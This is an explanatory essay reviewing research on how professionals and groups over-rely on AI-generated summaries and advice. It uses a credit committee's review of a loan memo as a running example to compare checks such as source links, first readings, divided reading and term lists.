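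Croom's participants were in a laboratory, but *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) studied professional stock analysts in their normal work, before and after the data company FactSet added AI to its platform in December 2023. The tool, Mercury, could answer questions in plain language, draw charts and draft presentations, and existing subscribers got it at no extra charge. The study covered 46,853 company analyses that US analysts issued from January 2022 to October 2024 and recorded which of them cited FactSet as a source.

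Reports may have been changing everywhere over that period, so they used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in reports that cite FactSet) − (change in other reports)

The estimated effect on the number of sources was 26%. For example, if reports citing FactSet went from 10 sources to 13 and the others went from 10 to 10.4, the effect would be 2.6 sources, or 26%. The reports citing FactSet also covered 24% more topics, used 21% more methods of analysis, and were more likely to come out within three days of a company's earnings announcement.

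However, the forecasts became less accurate, mainly among analysts who covered a complicated set of companies, had a small team or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. The effect was weak or absent for analysts with a lighter load. The richer reports also contained a greater mix of good and bad signals about the company, and forecasts tended to be worse when the signals conflicted.

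To test whether the AI was supplying poor information, Xue and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning model, to predict earnings from the signals in the reports, the companies' financial data and other analysts' recent forecasts. The model was slightly more accurate than the analysts overall, and its accuracy didn't fall after the AI arrived, even for the analysts with heavy workloads. The researchers conclude that the information was good enough but the analysts had too little attention to process it.

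This is reasonable but not conclusive. The random forest also had the financial data and the other analysts' forecasts, and it may have got most of its accuracy from them. If so, it would have stayed accurate even if the signals in the reports had become less useful. A comparison without those other inputs would be a stronger test.

Xue and colleagues also didn't observe anyone using Mercury. They know only that a report cited FactSet after the tool became available, and some of the other reports probably involved ChatGPT. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about a quarter to nearly half, so many of the later users were new and may have differed from the earlier ones. The researchers tried to rule this out by comparing reports by similar analysts. They also repeated the tests for three rival platforms, Bloomberg, Refinitiv and Capital IQ, and found no such changes, so a general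 industry trend is an unlikely explanation.

Whether AI saves committees time depends on what they do with it. A deal team that can produce a 90-page memo as easily as a 30-page one may well send the longer version, with more comparisons and scenarios. That memo could include the packaging company's 5% margin, accurate and properly cited, but a member with eight proposals to read would be less likely to give it much thought.

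### Investors who gained from AI

Some investors do seem to have made money from generative AI. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, found that hedge funds relying on it more had better returns. No public record shows which funds use AI, so they inferred it from the funds' trades. They had ChatGPT read companies' earnings calls and produce signals about each company, then measured:

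reliance = share of trading explained by financial data and ChatGPT's signals − share explained by financial data alone

If financial data explained 20% of the variation in a fund's trades and adding ChatGPT's signals raised this to 23%, the fund's reliance on ChatGPT would be 3 percentage points. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of reliance was associated with 2 to 4 percentage points more return a year, after adjusting for risk. Trades that agreed with ChatGPT's signals earned an average of 2.57% a quarter, compared with 0.35% for those that didn't.

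The gains went to large, older and more active hedge funds, and to those that had hired people with AI skills before ChatGPT came out. Small and young hedge funds did not benefit, and neither did investment companies that weren't hedge funds, which suggests that access to the chatbot isn't enough on its own.

The measure of reliance is the weak point, because a fund whose analysts listened to the calls and reached the same conclusions as ChatGPT would look like a heavy user of AI. By this measure, 21% of hedge funds had adopted generative AI in 2022, although ChatGPT only came out at the end of November (developers could use the underlying model from March). Sheng and colleagues also surveyed fund managers, and those who reported using AI tended to score higher on the measure. This makes the measure believable on average, but some of the extra return may still reflect funds' skill at interpreting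 earnings calls rather than their use of AI.

A hedge fund that makes hundreds of trades profits if its AI signals are right a little more often than chance, and one bad summary hardly matters. The bank's credit committee can't use AI this way because it is judging a single $40 million loan to a packaging company.

The evidence of benefit is more modest for individual documents. In Kim and colleagues' study, the model's general summaries seemed to explain share prices better than the originals. They also had the model write summaries on a single subject, such as financial performance, and judged that it did this well, though they warn that they are re-evaluating these results too. A bank could similarly ask for a summary of everything in the file that bears on leverage.

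Summaries may also help by encouraging questions. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI Summarized Disclosures* reports a field experiment on online calls where investors question company managers. When investors had AI summaries, more of the questions came from less experienced people, and managers gave longer and more detailed answers. Summaries could have a similar effect in a committee if they gave junior members the confidence to speak. However, the researchers think the summaries worked by giving the conversation focal points, and a summary can't direct attention to a covenant it leaves out.

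### Reading a deal memo

Only the analysts and fund managers in these studies were professional investors doing their real jobs, so their results are the best guide to how a deal team or committee would perform. However, nobody observed how they used the AI. The workload finding is probably the safest to apply to investment firms, because it doesn't depend on a particular tool or on participants taking an artificial task seriously. A firm should worry more about memos that a risk officer reviews four to a day than about one that arrives in a quiet week.

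The MIT Solve screeners fall between professionals and the public. They did real work, but most were not experts and none were deciding on a loan or a purchase. The experts were as easily swayed as the others, which is a warning against relying on seniority. By analogy, a committee should be most careful with sentences in a memo that give an opinion and then argue for it, such as "Management has a credible plan to protect its margins." The covenant ratio is an objective matter, and on objective matters screeners followed the AI no more often when it gave reasons. But they could look the facts up in the application, whereas a committee member without the credit agreement would find the ratio as hard to check as the opinion about management.

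Croom's results concern private investors and are the hardest to apply to a credit officer. Someone who has analysed companies for twenty years probably has a more realistic idea of what they can do unaided, and a conversation with a chatbot may not change it much. This is uncertain, though, because Anthropic's analysts were professionals and many still took credit for choices that the agent had steered.

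None of these experiments measured how much people remember of a document they read with a summary attached, which matters when committee members vote days after reading. *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a test of this for news articles, designed by Tony Cho, Allen Huang, Joseph Pacelli and Kristina Rennekamp. They compare how share prices and trading respond to 1,734 *Wall Street Journal* articles, about a third of which carried an AI summary. That comparison could mislead if the newspaper adds summaries mainly to certain kinds of story, but the researchers also run an experiment in which business school students are randomly given articles with or without a summary and then try to recall them.

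Students reading the news have little in common with a credit committee, but a bank could run the same test on its own staff with old memos. Half would read the memo with an AI summary on top, and half would read it without one. Two days later, the bank would ask them all how far the packaging company's earnings could fall before it reached its covenant limit.

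## What changes when a whole committee reads the same summary

Most participants in the experiments so far worked alone. A committee has several members, so an error should get through only if all of them miss it. This protection is weaker when everyone has read the same AI summary, because they tend to miss the same things. Groups also spend most of their time discussing what everyone already knows, and people may check less when they think a colleague has checked.

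### Why more readers may not help

Suppose five members of the bank's credit committee each read the source documents, and each independently has a 30% chance of noticing a given problem. The chance that all five miss it is 0.7 to the power of 5, or about 17%, so the committee notices it about 83% of the time.

This assumes the members are independent, meaning that if one misses a problem, the others are no more likely to miss it. Now suppose half of all problems are invisible to everyone, perhaps because they are in a document nobody opens, and each member has a 60% chance of noticing each of the rest. Each member still notices 30% of all problems. But the committee notices just under 50%, because it finds nearly all the visible problems and none of the others.

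| Number of members | Problems noticed if members are independent | Problems noticed if half are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

If half the problems can't be seen in the summary, doubling the committee from five members to ten barely helps. Having one of the five read the unopened document would help far more. If that member had a 60% chance of noticing each problem in it, the share of problems the committee catches would rise from 49% to 79%.

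Each member notices 30% of the problems in both columns, so a bank can't tell from individual results which column applies to it. It would have to look at how often two members notice the same problem, which would be 9% of the time if they notice problems independently (30% of 30%) and 18% if half the problems are invisible.

If all five members read only a memo that omits the covenant, none of them will learn from it how close the packaging company is to its limit. A member who knows that loans like this usually have a leverage covenant might still ask about it, but members with similar careers tend to miss the same questions. Software used for every memo could also omit covenants from all of them, whereas an analyst who overlooks covenants affects only that analyst's loans.

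### What groups leave out of the discussion

Noticing a problem helps the committee only if the member mentions it. If five members each independently notice a problem 30% of the time, at least one of them notices it in 83% of cases. If each member who notices it then independently speaks up half the time, the committee hears about it in only 56% of cases.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes an experiment in which 228 university students read about three fictional candidates for student body president and chose one in groups of four. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two each had four good and four bad. When every member read the full descriptions, 83% of the groups chose A.

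In another version, each member learned only two of A's good points and all four of A's bad points, but all four of B's good points and only one of B's bad points. Together the members still had every fact, so they could have worked out through discussion that A was better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Groups whose members had partial information tended to choose the candidate with the most support before the discussion, and what members remembered afterwards suggested that talking had mostly preserved their distorted picture.

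Stasser and Titus give two reasons to expect this. First, a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all five committee members know comes up 83% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Second, people argue for what they already prefer, and here their preferences came from incomplete information.

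The facts that a group neglects are often the useful ones. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the facts that all three members knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed the facts that a single member knew.

In a credit committee, the memo is what everyone knows. Suppose the packaging memo makes four points in favour of renewing the loan on the old terms: sales are rising, margins are steady, a supermarket chain has signed a new contract, and the company complies with its covenants. Each of the five members also happens to know one worrying fact that isn't in the memo:

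- EBITDA is only 5% above the level at which the company would reach its covenant limit.
- The largest customer is talking to another supplier.
- The company's cheap energy contract is about to expire.
- The finance director is leaving.
- A competitor is building a factory nearby.

Each member sees four reasons to renew on the old terms and one reason not to. Together they have five reasons not to, but they will probably spend most of the meeting discussing sales and margins.

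Stasser and Titus arranged their facts to mislead, and their students had nothing at stake. In a memo, the right answer usually isn't hidden so neatly, and a risk officer has a duty to raise concerns. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often committees make this mistake. It does suggest a problem with dividing the source documents among the members. The committee would have more facts to draw on, but each would be known to only one person.

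### Groups that use AI

No published study appears to measure over-reliance on AI in a sitting investment or credit committee. Advent's account of its IC Robot doesn't cover how often members accepted something that was wrong. Laboratory research on groups is also at an early stage. Natali et al. (2026) compare groups that deliberate before seeing the AI's answer with groups that see it first, and describe their study as a first of its kind.

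*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct comparison of groups and individuals. In the study, 326 people recruited online predicted whether real defendants had reoffended within two years. They saw a profile of each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a program that several US states have used to predict reoffending. Ninety-three participants worked alone, and the rest formed 92 groups of two or three that talked in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer.

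| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups accepted the AI's wrong recommendations more often than individuals did and rejected its correct ones less often, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The AI was right on only about 57% of the cases, so following it more often could not help much. Following a more accurate tool more often would help more, but a committee that did so would also miss more of the tool's mistakes.

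One reason for the difference may be that some groups used the AI to settle disagreements. In the chat logs, one participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." A rough calculation fits this explanation. Suppose each person was inclined to follow wrong advice 53% of the time, as the individuals did. Groups of three that went with the majority would follow it 54% of the time. Pairs that went with the machine whenever they disagreed would reject wrong advice only when both members wanted to (22% of the time) and follow it the other 78%. Given the mix of pairs and threes in the experiment, groups would follow wrong advice about 65% of the time. By the same method, they would reject right advice about 23% of the time. Both figures are close to what Chiang and colleagues observed, though they did not test this rule, and real groups would not apply it so strictly.

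An AI summary's recommendation could also sway committees that need consensus or have an even number of members. If the four partners of a typical venture firm split two to two and the AI-drafted memo opens with a recommendation, that recommendation may decide the matter. The partners can't fall back on a recommendation if the memo doesn't include one, and they don't need to if the chair has a casting vote.

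Choosing members who think differently might not solve the problem. In an exploratory analysis, Chiang and colleagues compared groups by how much their members' earlier predictions, made without AI, had differed. The more diverse groups relied less on the AI, but they were no more accurate.

In older aviation research, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to report (errors of omission) and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. In related experiments, crews of professional pilots also showed the bias.

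How people did alone is the baseline for judging how much a second person could have helped. Skitka's report to NASA on the same line of research, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges and a map during simulated flights. Half had a computer aid that announced events but failed to report six out of 100. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though they knew the gauges were always accurate.

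Missing 2.44 of six events is a miss rate of 41%. If two people with that rate had watched the gauges independently, both would have missed the same event only about 17% of the time. The crews showed no such improvement over people working alone. Perhaps both members were relying on the same aid to detect events, much as committee members may rely on a memo to identify problems with a loan.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. It adds that training and instructions can't prevent it, which is more pessimistic than the crew study's result on errors of commission.

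### Second opinions

Seeing another person's view can reduce over-reliance on an AI, but it can also increase under-reliance. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 428 people online to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave its answer each time and was right on 15 of them. Some participants also saw an answer from another person, who had judged the review without seeing the AI's. These participants over-relied less on the AI but under-relied more, so their accuracy didn't change significantly.

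When the second opinion contradicted the AI, participants followed the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. In the version with the most disagreement, the second opinions matched the AI's answer on only about six of the 20 reviews (30%). Even if the AI was right on all six, the second opinions would have been correct on only 11 of the 20, barely better than guessing. An experienced risk officer should give much better second opinions, so the experiment probably understates how much one can help.

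In another experiment with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from a different AI. The label made no significant difference. They then let 336 people choose when to see a second opinion. Among those who asked for at least one, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for another view may already be more careful, so the option itself may not explain the whole drop.

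Second opinions reduced over-reliance in Lu's study, while working in a group increased it in Chiang's experiment. One likely reason is that Lu's second opinions came from people who hadn't seen the AI's answer, while everyone in Chiang's groups saw it before they talked. The tasks also differed, and Lu's participants couldn't discuss anything, so the comparison doesn't prove that this was the reason. But it suggests that a risk officer who assesses the packaging company from its accounts and credit agreement protects the committee better than one who comments on the AI-drafted memo.

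### Several AI advisers

A bank could also get a second opinion from additional AI tools. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested the effect of advice from multiple AIs in an online experiment in Japan with 348 people. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. For each of 50 cases, they answered alone, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

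Three AIs led to better decisions than one on income (73.7% correct compared with 70.6%) and on dating (a median of 68% compared with 64%), but not on reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. The number of AIs had little consistent effect on how much people relied on them.

What mattered more was whether the AIs agreed. The table shows what people did when they had disagreed with the majority of three AIs.

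| Task | AIs' verdict | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong | Switched to the right answer when the majority was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 21% | 90% |
| Income | Two to one | 60% | 46% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 42% | 54% |
| Reoffending | Two to one | 75% | 31% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 32% | 59% |
| Dating | Two to one | 65% | 37% |

People over-relied on AI advice more when the AIs were unanimous, and a single dissenting AI reduced this over-reliance. Dissent also made people less willing to accept good advice. With five AIs, a four-to-one split still improved people's accuracy, but a three-to-two split didn't, and some participants said disagreement confused them.

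Trusting a unanimous verdict is sensible if the advisers are independent. Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time will all be right in 34.3% of cases and all be wrong in 2.7%, so when they agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right about 93% of the time. If they are copies of the same model, their agreement adds no evidence, and they are still right only 70% of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba's AIs were between these extremes, since they were different models trained on cases from the same data.

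Committee members could easily mistake AI summaries of the same memo for independent advice. Suppose three members each ask a different chatbot to shorten the packaging memo, and all three chatbots describe the loan as low-risk. The summaries all come from one text, so if it omits the covenant, they will too. A bank that wants some dissent could assign that role to a member or to software. Chiang, Lu and colleagues gave it to a language model in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*.

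### When everyone trusts the previous reviewer

People usually review a loan in sequence, so each reviewer can reasonably assume that the others have done some checking. The risk is that the analyst trusts the tool, the risk officer trusts the analyst, the committee trusts both, and nobody opens the credit agreement.

Suppose the analyst, the risk officer and the committee chair would each catch a wrong leverage ratio 80% of the time if they checked it against the sources. If all three check independently, the error gets through less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if each checks only one loan in four because they expect the others to check, each catches 20% of errors, and 51% get past all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A single reviewer who always checked would let 20% through.

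Each person can reasonably check less when they expect others to check. In the earlier example, a check that took $10 worth of effort saved the analyst an expected $25. If the analyst believes that the risk officer will catch 80% of any errors before they do harm, the saving falls to $5 and the check is no longer worth the effort. The risk officer can make the same calculation about the analyst. Both then stop checking because each expects the other to catch the errors.

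Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less responsible when others share a task. Evidence that it causes over-reliance on AI is limited. Chiang and colleagues asked participants to divide the credit or blame for each decision between themselves, the AI and any teammates. Relative to an equal split, group members gave themselves less credit for right decisions, and the AI more, than individuals did. For wrong decisions, there was no significant difference relative to an equal split. But an equal share is half for someone working alone with the AI and a third for a member of a group of three, so each group member may still have taken less of the blame. The experiment didn't test whether taking less credit or blame made anyone less careful.

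There is better evidence that a person's involvement makes AI advice more persuasive. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at two branches of a large German savings bank. First, 27 bankers assessed personal loans with the help of an AI's risk ratings. Their recommendations differed from the AI's about 30% of the time but were not significantly more or less accurate. The researchers then asked customers whether they would invest €100 in each of ten loans, first without advice and then with it. Some customers got the AI's advice, some got advice from a banker who had used the AI, and some got the same banker's advice without being told that AI was involved. The analysis covered 130 customers.

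Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when they knew a banker had worked on it with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. On the four loans where both sources gave the same advice, customers followed it 79.2% of the time when a banker was involved and 68.3% of the time when it came from the AI alone. The effect was concentrated in the riskier loans.

Customers followed the advice about as often when they didn't know that AI had played a part, so they don't seem to have thought that a banker and an AI made a better team. Yang and colleagues tested several explanations in an online follow-up with 87 people. The best-supported was emotional trust, meaning roughly that people felt more comfortable relying on a person, especially when unsure. Beliefs about accuracy didn't explain the effect. Neither did a feeling that the adviser shared responsibility for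 the decision, though with so few participants the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The extra trust helped the customers earn more, because the advice was reasonably good. But seven of the ten recommendations were right with or without the banker, so the banker's involvement made the advice more persuasive but no more accurate. Yang and colleagues warn that a banker's involvement could also lead people to rely on bad advice.

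These were customers making small investments, with no training in credit. Committee members know more about loans and often know the analyst, whose record may justify their trust. They may still assume from an analyst's name on the packaging memo that someone has checked it against the credit agreement, when the analyst has only corrected the wording.

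## Keeping the source documents in the review

A committee member with eight proposals to get through won't keep reading every credit agreement for long, even if the bank requires it. Banks need quicker ways to bring reviewers back to the documents, and these differ in which errors they catch. The table compares five of them on two faulty versions of the packaging memo. One version gives leverage as 3.2 times EBITDA instead of 3.8, and the other omits the covenant. The times are rough guesses for one loan.

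| What reviewers do | Would they find the wrong ratio? | Would they find the missing covenant? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a link from each statement to its source | Yes, if the links cover EBITDA as well as debt | No | 30 minutes |
| Read the main documents before the memo | Probably | Probably | 1 hour |
| Divide the documents among named readers | Only if one reader has both the accounts and the agreement | Yes, if the reader of the agreement speaks up | 1 hour per reader |
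| Copy a fixed list of terms from the documents | Yes | Yes, if covenants are on the list | 50 minutes |
| Search the documents for facts the memo lacks | Only by chance | Probably | 1 to 2 hours |

### Links from each statement to its source

A good link takes the reviewer from a sentence in the memo straight to the source passage it is based on. If that cuts a check from five minutes to 30 seconds, checking all 60 statements takes half an hour instead of five hours. The analyst who skipped a check because it cost $10 in effort and saved an expected $5 would also find it worthwhile again, because a 30-second check costs only $1.

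Most people don't open links, though. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in the answers, which had zero, one or five citations. People checked a citation on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that included them, or 9.8%. At that rate, a reader would check about six of the packaging memo's 60 links.

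Asking people to judge accuracy doesn't seem to do much to make them check sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students do this with nine chatbots, and hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% for every chatbot. People describe themselves as more careful than this. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), only 11% of users said they don't verify AI output at all.

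Citations can do harm when readers don't open them, because they still raise trust in the answer. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with citations more, even when the software had picked the citations at random from other people's questions. Relevant citations raised trust further, but five citations raised it no more than one did. People who checked a citation trusted the answer less, perhaps because they already had doubts.

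The chatbot wrote each answer first, and the researchers then searched the web for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations were not the sources of the answers. A vendor could add links to a credit memo in the same way. A bank should therefore ask whether each link leads to the passage the model used or to one that merely resembles the memo's wording.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports other experiments in which sources reduced over-reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones. It adds that junk or broken links would presumably not have this effect.

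People seem much more likely to open source documents that are close at hand. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the AI had got wrong. Two evidence documents were one click away on the same screen. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier experiments with links to outside websites, 10% to 28% clicked. The tasks differed, so the layout may not explain the whole gap, but a bank could cheaply copy the layout by putting the source passage in the margin of the memo.

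Showing reviewers the source passage also works better than giving them an AI's assurance that the statement is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third had only another AI's explanation of the answer.

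| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last row follows from the two above it. If 30% of the answers are wrong,

share of wrong answers accepted = 0.5 + (answers accepted − correct judgements) / 0.6

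For the AI explanation, that is 0.5 + (0.865 − 0.808) / 0.6, or about 60%. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy and were equally confident. But people with the explanation accepted nearly every right answer and most of the wrong ones, so they were poor at catching errors.

The three paragraphs worked less well for answers that drew on several parts of the article, though the difference from the full text was not statistically significant. The leverage ratio is this kind of answer, so the statement needs links to the net debt, the EBITDA figure, the agreement's definition of EBITDA and the 4.0 limit, rather than a single link to the audited accounts.

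### A first reading before the memo

Before opening the memo, the risk officer could read the credit agreement, the latest accounts and the forecast, and write down a leverage ratio, the main risks and a provisional rating. An officer who has just written "3.8 against a limit of 4.0" should notice if the memo gives a different ratio or leaves it out.

The order in which people read things affects their opinions. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products, each with an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews. Half the summaries were positive and half negative, regardless of the actual reviews. The summary moved people's opinion of the product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

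Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. They were imagining buying a friend something like a dog leash or garbage bags, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how much a summary would influence a decision on a $40 million loan. But a risk officer who reads the AI summary first has no obvious protection against the same influence.

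Deciding before seeing an AI's advice is a form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions but misread a quarter of the photographs. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

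When the AI was wrong, people identified the right ingredient only 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and 27% of the time with the three forcing designs. People without AI were right 49% of the time on the same photographs, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Across all the photographs, forcing made no significant difference to performance. Buçinca and colleagues also found no significant difference between the three designs, so their results don't show that answering first is better than a 30-second wait. People gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more from forcing.

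A later test used longer documents, which are closer to a committee memo. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of them with planted errors. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some had to do both, and a control group did neither.

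People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. They did significantly better than people who got the what-if questions, but not significantly better than the control group. In another analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, they had lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although the group that got them accepted the most faulty drafts. A bank that chose its review steps by asking reviewers what they liked could easily choose less effective ones.

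This mixed record is typical. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to improve reliance helped in seven, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six.

People who form a view first may not stick to it. The pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues had each made their own estimates weeks earlier, but they still moved towards the AI's estimates, whether or not those were accurate. They had probably forgotten their own by then. With a risk officer's written note, the committee could compare the original view with the memo and ask about any figure that had changed.

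This step takes an experienced person about an hour per loan, so a bank might reserve it for large or unusual loans. One person reading the documents first is probably enough, provided the officer's note reaches the committee unedited.

### Dividing the documents among readers

Several people can share the reading. In the earlier calculation, the share of problems the committee noticed rose from 49% to 79% when one member read the document nobody else had opened. Naming who reads each document also removes the excuse that somebody else was probably checking it.

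Facts known to only one reader may go unmentioned. Suppose a reader notices 60% of problems and, if nobody asks, mentions half of those. The committee then hears of 30% of the problems. If every reader has to hand in a short note before the meeting, it hears of 60%. Giving each document to a second reader who also hands in a note raises this to 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), but doubles the reading time. A note takes only a few minutes, so it brings far more problems to the committee for the time spent than a second reader does.

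Dividing the file by document can also reproduce a fault of AI summaries. If one member reads the accounts and another the credit agreement, neither can tell that the ratio in the memo uses the wrong EBITDA. Dividing the file by question is better. The member responsible for leverage would get the accounts, the agreement and the forecast, and the member responsible for customers would get the sales contracts and the list of unpaid invoices.

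No experiment seems to have tested divided reading in a credit committee, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and research into how groups share information.

### A fixed list of terms

A bank can decide in advance which facts every memo must contain, and have someone copy them from the documents. The entries for the packaging company might start like this:

| Term | Wording or figure in the document | Where |
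|---|---|---|
| Leverage limit | Net debt may not exceed 4.0 times EBITDA | Credit agreement, page 87 |
| Definition of EBITDA | Excludes one-off gains | Credit agreement, page 12 |
| Current leverage | $76 million / $20 million = 3.8 | Audited accounts |
| Fall in EBITDA that would use up the margin | 5% | Calculated from the above |
| Past waivers of the covenant | | |

The table's main benefit is that an empty row prompts people to ask about missing information they wouldn't notice in prose. Here, somebody has to find out whether the bank has ever waived the covenant or record that the file doesn't contain the answer.

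Whoever fills in the list should copy the wording from the source documents before reading the memo. If they copy it from the memo instead, any error in the memo will also appear in the list. Software can find the likely passages. This should save time without much risk, judging by how well people did with three paragraphs in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. But a person has to read each passage, since the software may have found the limit in an old version of the agreement.

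Checking ten terms at five minutes each would take 50 minutes, or less with links. The evidence for lists comes mostly from medicine. Buçinca and colleagues count checklists among the forcing steps that hospitals use, and cite research in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than training did. That research didn't concern covenants, and a list can't include a risk nobody foresaw. For example, a standard list probably won't have a row for a clause that lets the packaging company's largest customer cancel its contract when the factory changes hands.

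### Checking statements and searching for omissions

A reviewer without time to check all 60 statements could check 20 at random. Suppose three of the 60 are wrong. The chance that the sample misses all three is

(40 × 39 × 38) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 29%

so the reviewer has a 71% chance of finding at least one, assuming that a check always reveals an error. On average, the sample includes only one of the three, so a reviewer who finds an error should go on to check the rest. Raising the chance to 95% would take 38 statements. If only the leverage ratio is wrong, a sample of 20 has just a one in three chance of including it. It therefore makes sense to check the few statements that could change the decision every time, and to use random checks to find out whether the rest of the memo is careless.

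Checking a sample of the 60 statements can't reveal the missing covenant, because the covenant isn't among them. To find omissions, reviewers have to start from the documents. Someone who hasn't seen the memo goes through them and lists the facts that could change the decision or its terms. A colleague then looks for each fact in the memo and marks it as present, absent, or present without its context. "The company complies with its leverage covenant" would be marked as present without its context, because it leaves out the 5% margin. Reading pages at random can easily miss an important fact. If the agreement has 120 pages and the limit is on one of them, a reviewer who reads 12 pages has a 10% chance of seeing it.

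Software can help by showing which documents a summary underrepresents. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, built a screen that maps documents either by how they relate to the summary's sentences or by how similar they are to each other. In their example, a summary of 60 news articles covered mainly business stories, and the map showed a cluster of 26 science articles that the summary had largely left out.

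A test with 18 people compared the two maps with an ordinary list of documents. All three versions had the same links from claims to evidence. People got an average of 8.6 out of ten tasks right with either map and 6.3 with the list. The map arranged around the summary also cut the time from about 12 minutes to eight. Most of the gain came from questions about which topics the documents covered and which documents mattered. The maps made little difference when people had to decide whether a claim was true to its sources.

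A map like this could show that the memo doesn't use the environmental reports. It probably wouldn't show that the memo omits the covenant, because other statements in the memo would draw on the same credit agreement. The bank could also have a second model list the material facts without access to the memo, but that model may miss the same kinds of facts as the first, so its list is best used alongside the human reader's.

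### When explanations help

Explanations have had mixed results. In Wang, Zhang and Lu's loan experiment, showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made them more selective about overriding it. At MIT Solve, written reasons made screeners more likely to go along with GPT-4 when it rejected an entry on subjective grounds.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest a way to reconcile such results. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the ease of going along with it, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so it is unsurprising that the explanation didn't help.

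They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance. In harder ones, where solving them alone took more effort, people with explanations over-relied less. Over-reliance also fell more when the explanations were easier to follow or the reward for the right answer was larger. People put a higher monetary value on an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation simpler.

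The loan results fit this fairly well. Evaluators could compare the algorithm's reasons, such as a steady income, with the application in seconds. They could also spot a contradiction between the reasons and the recommendation without looking anything up. But they could check a written argument that a health venture lacks promise only by judging the venture again.

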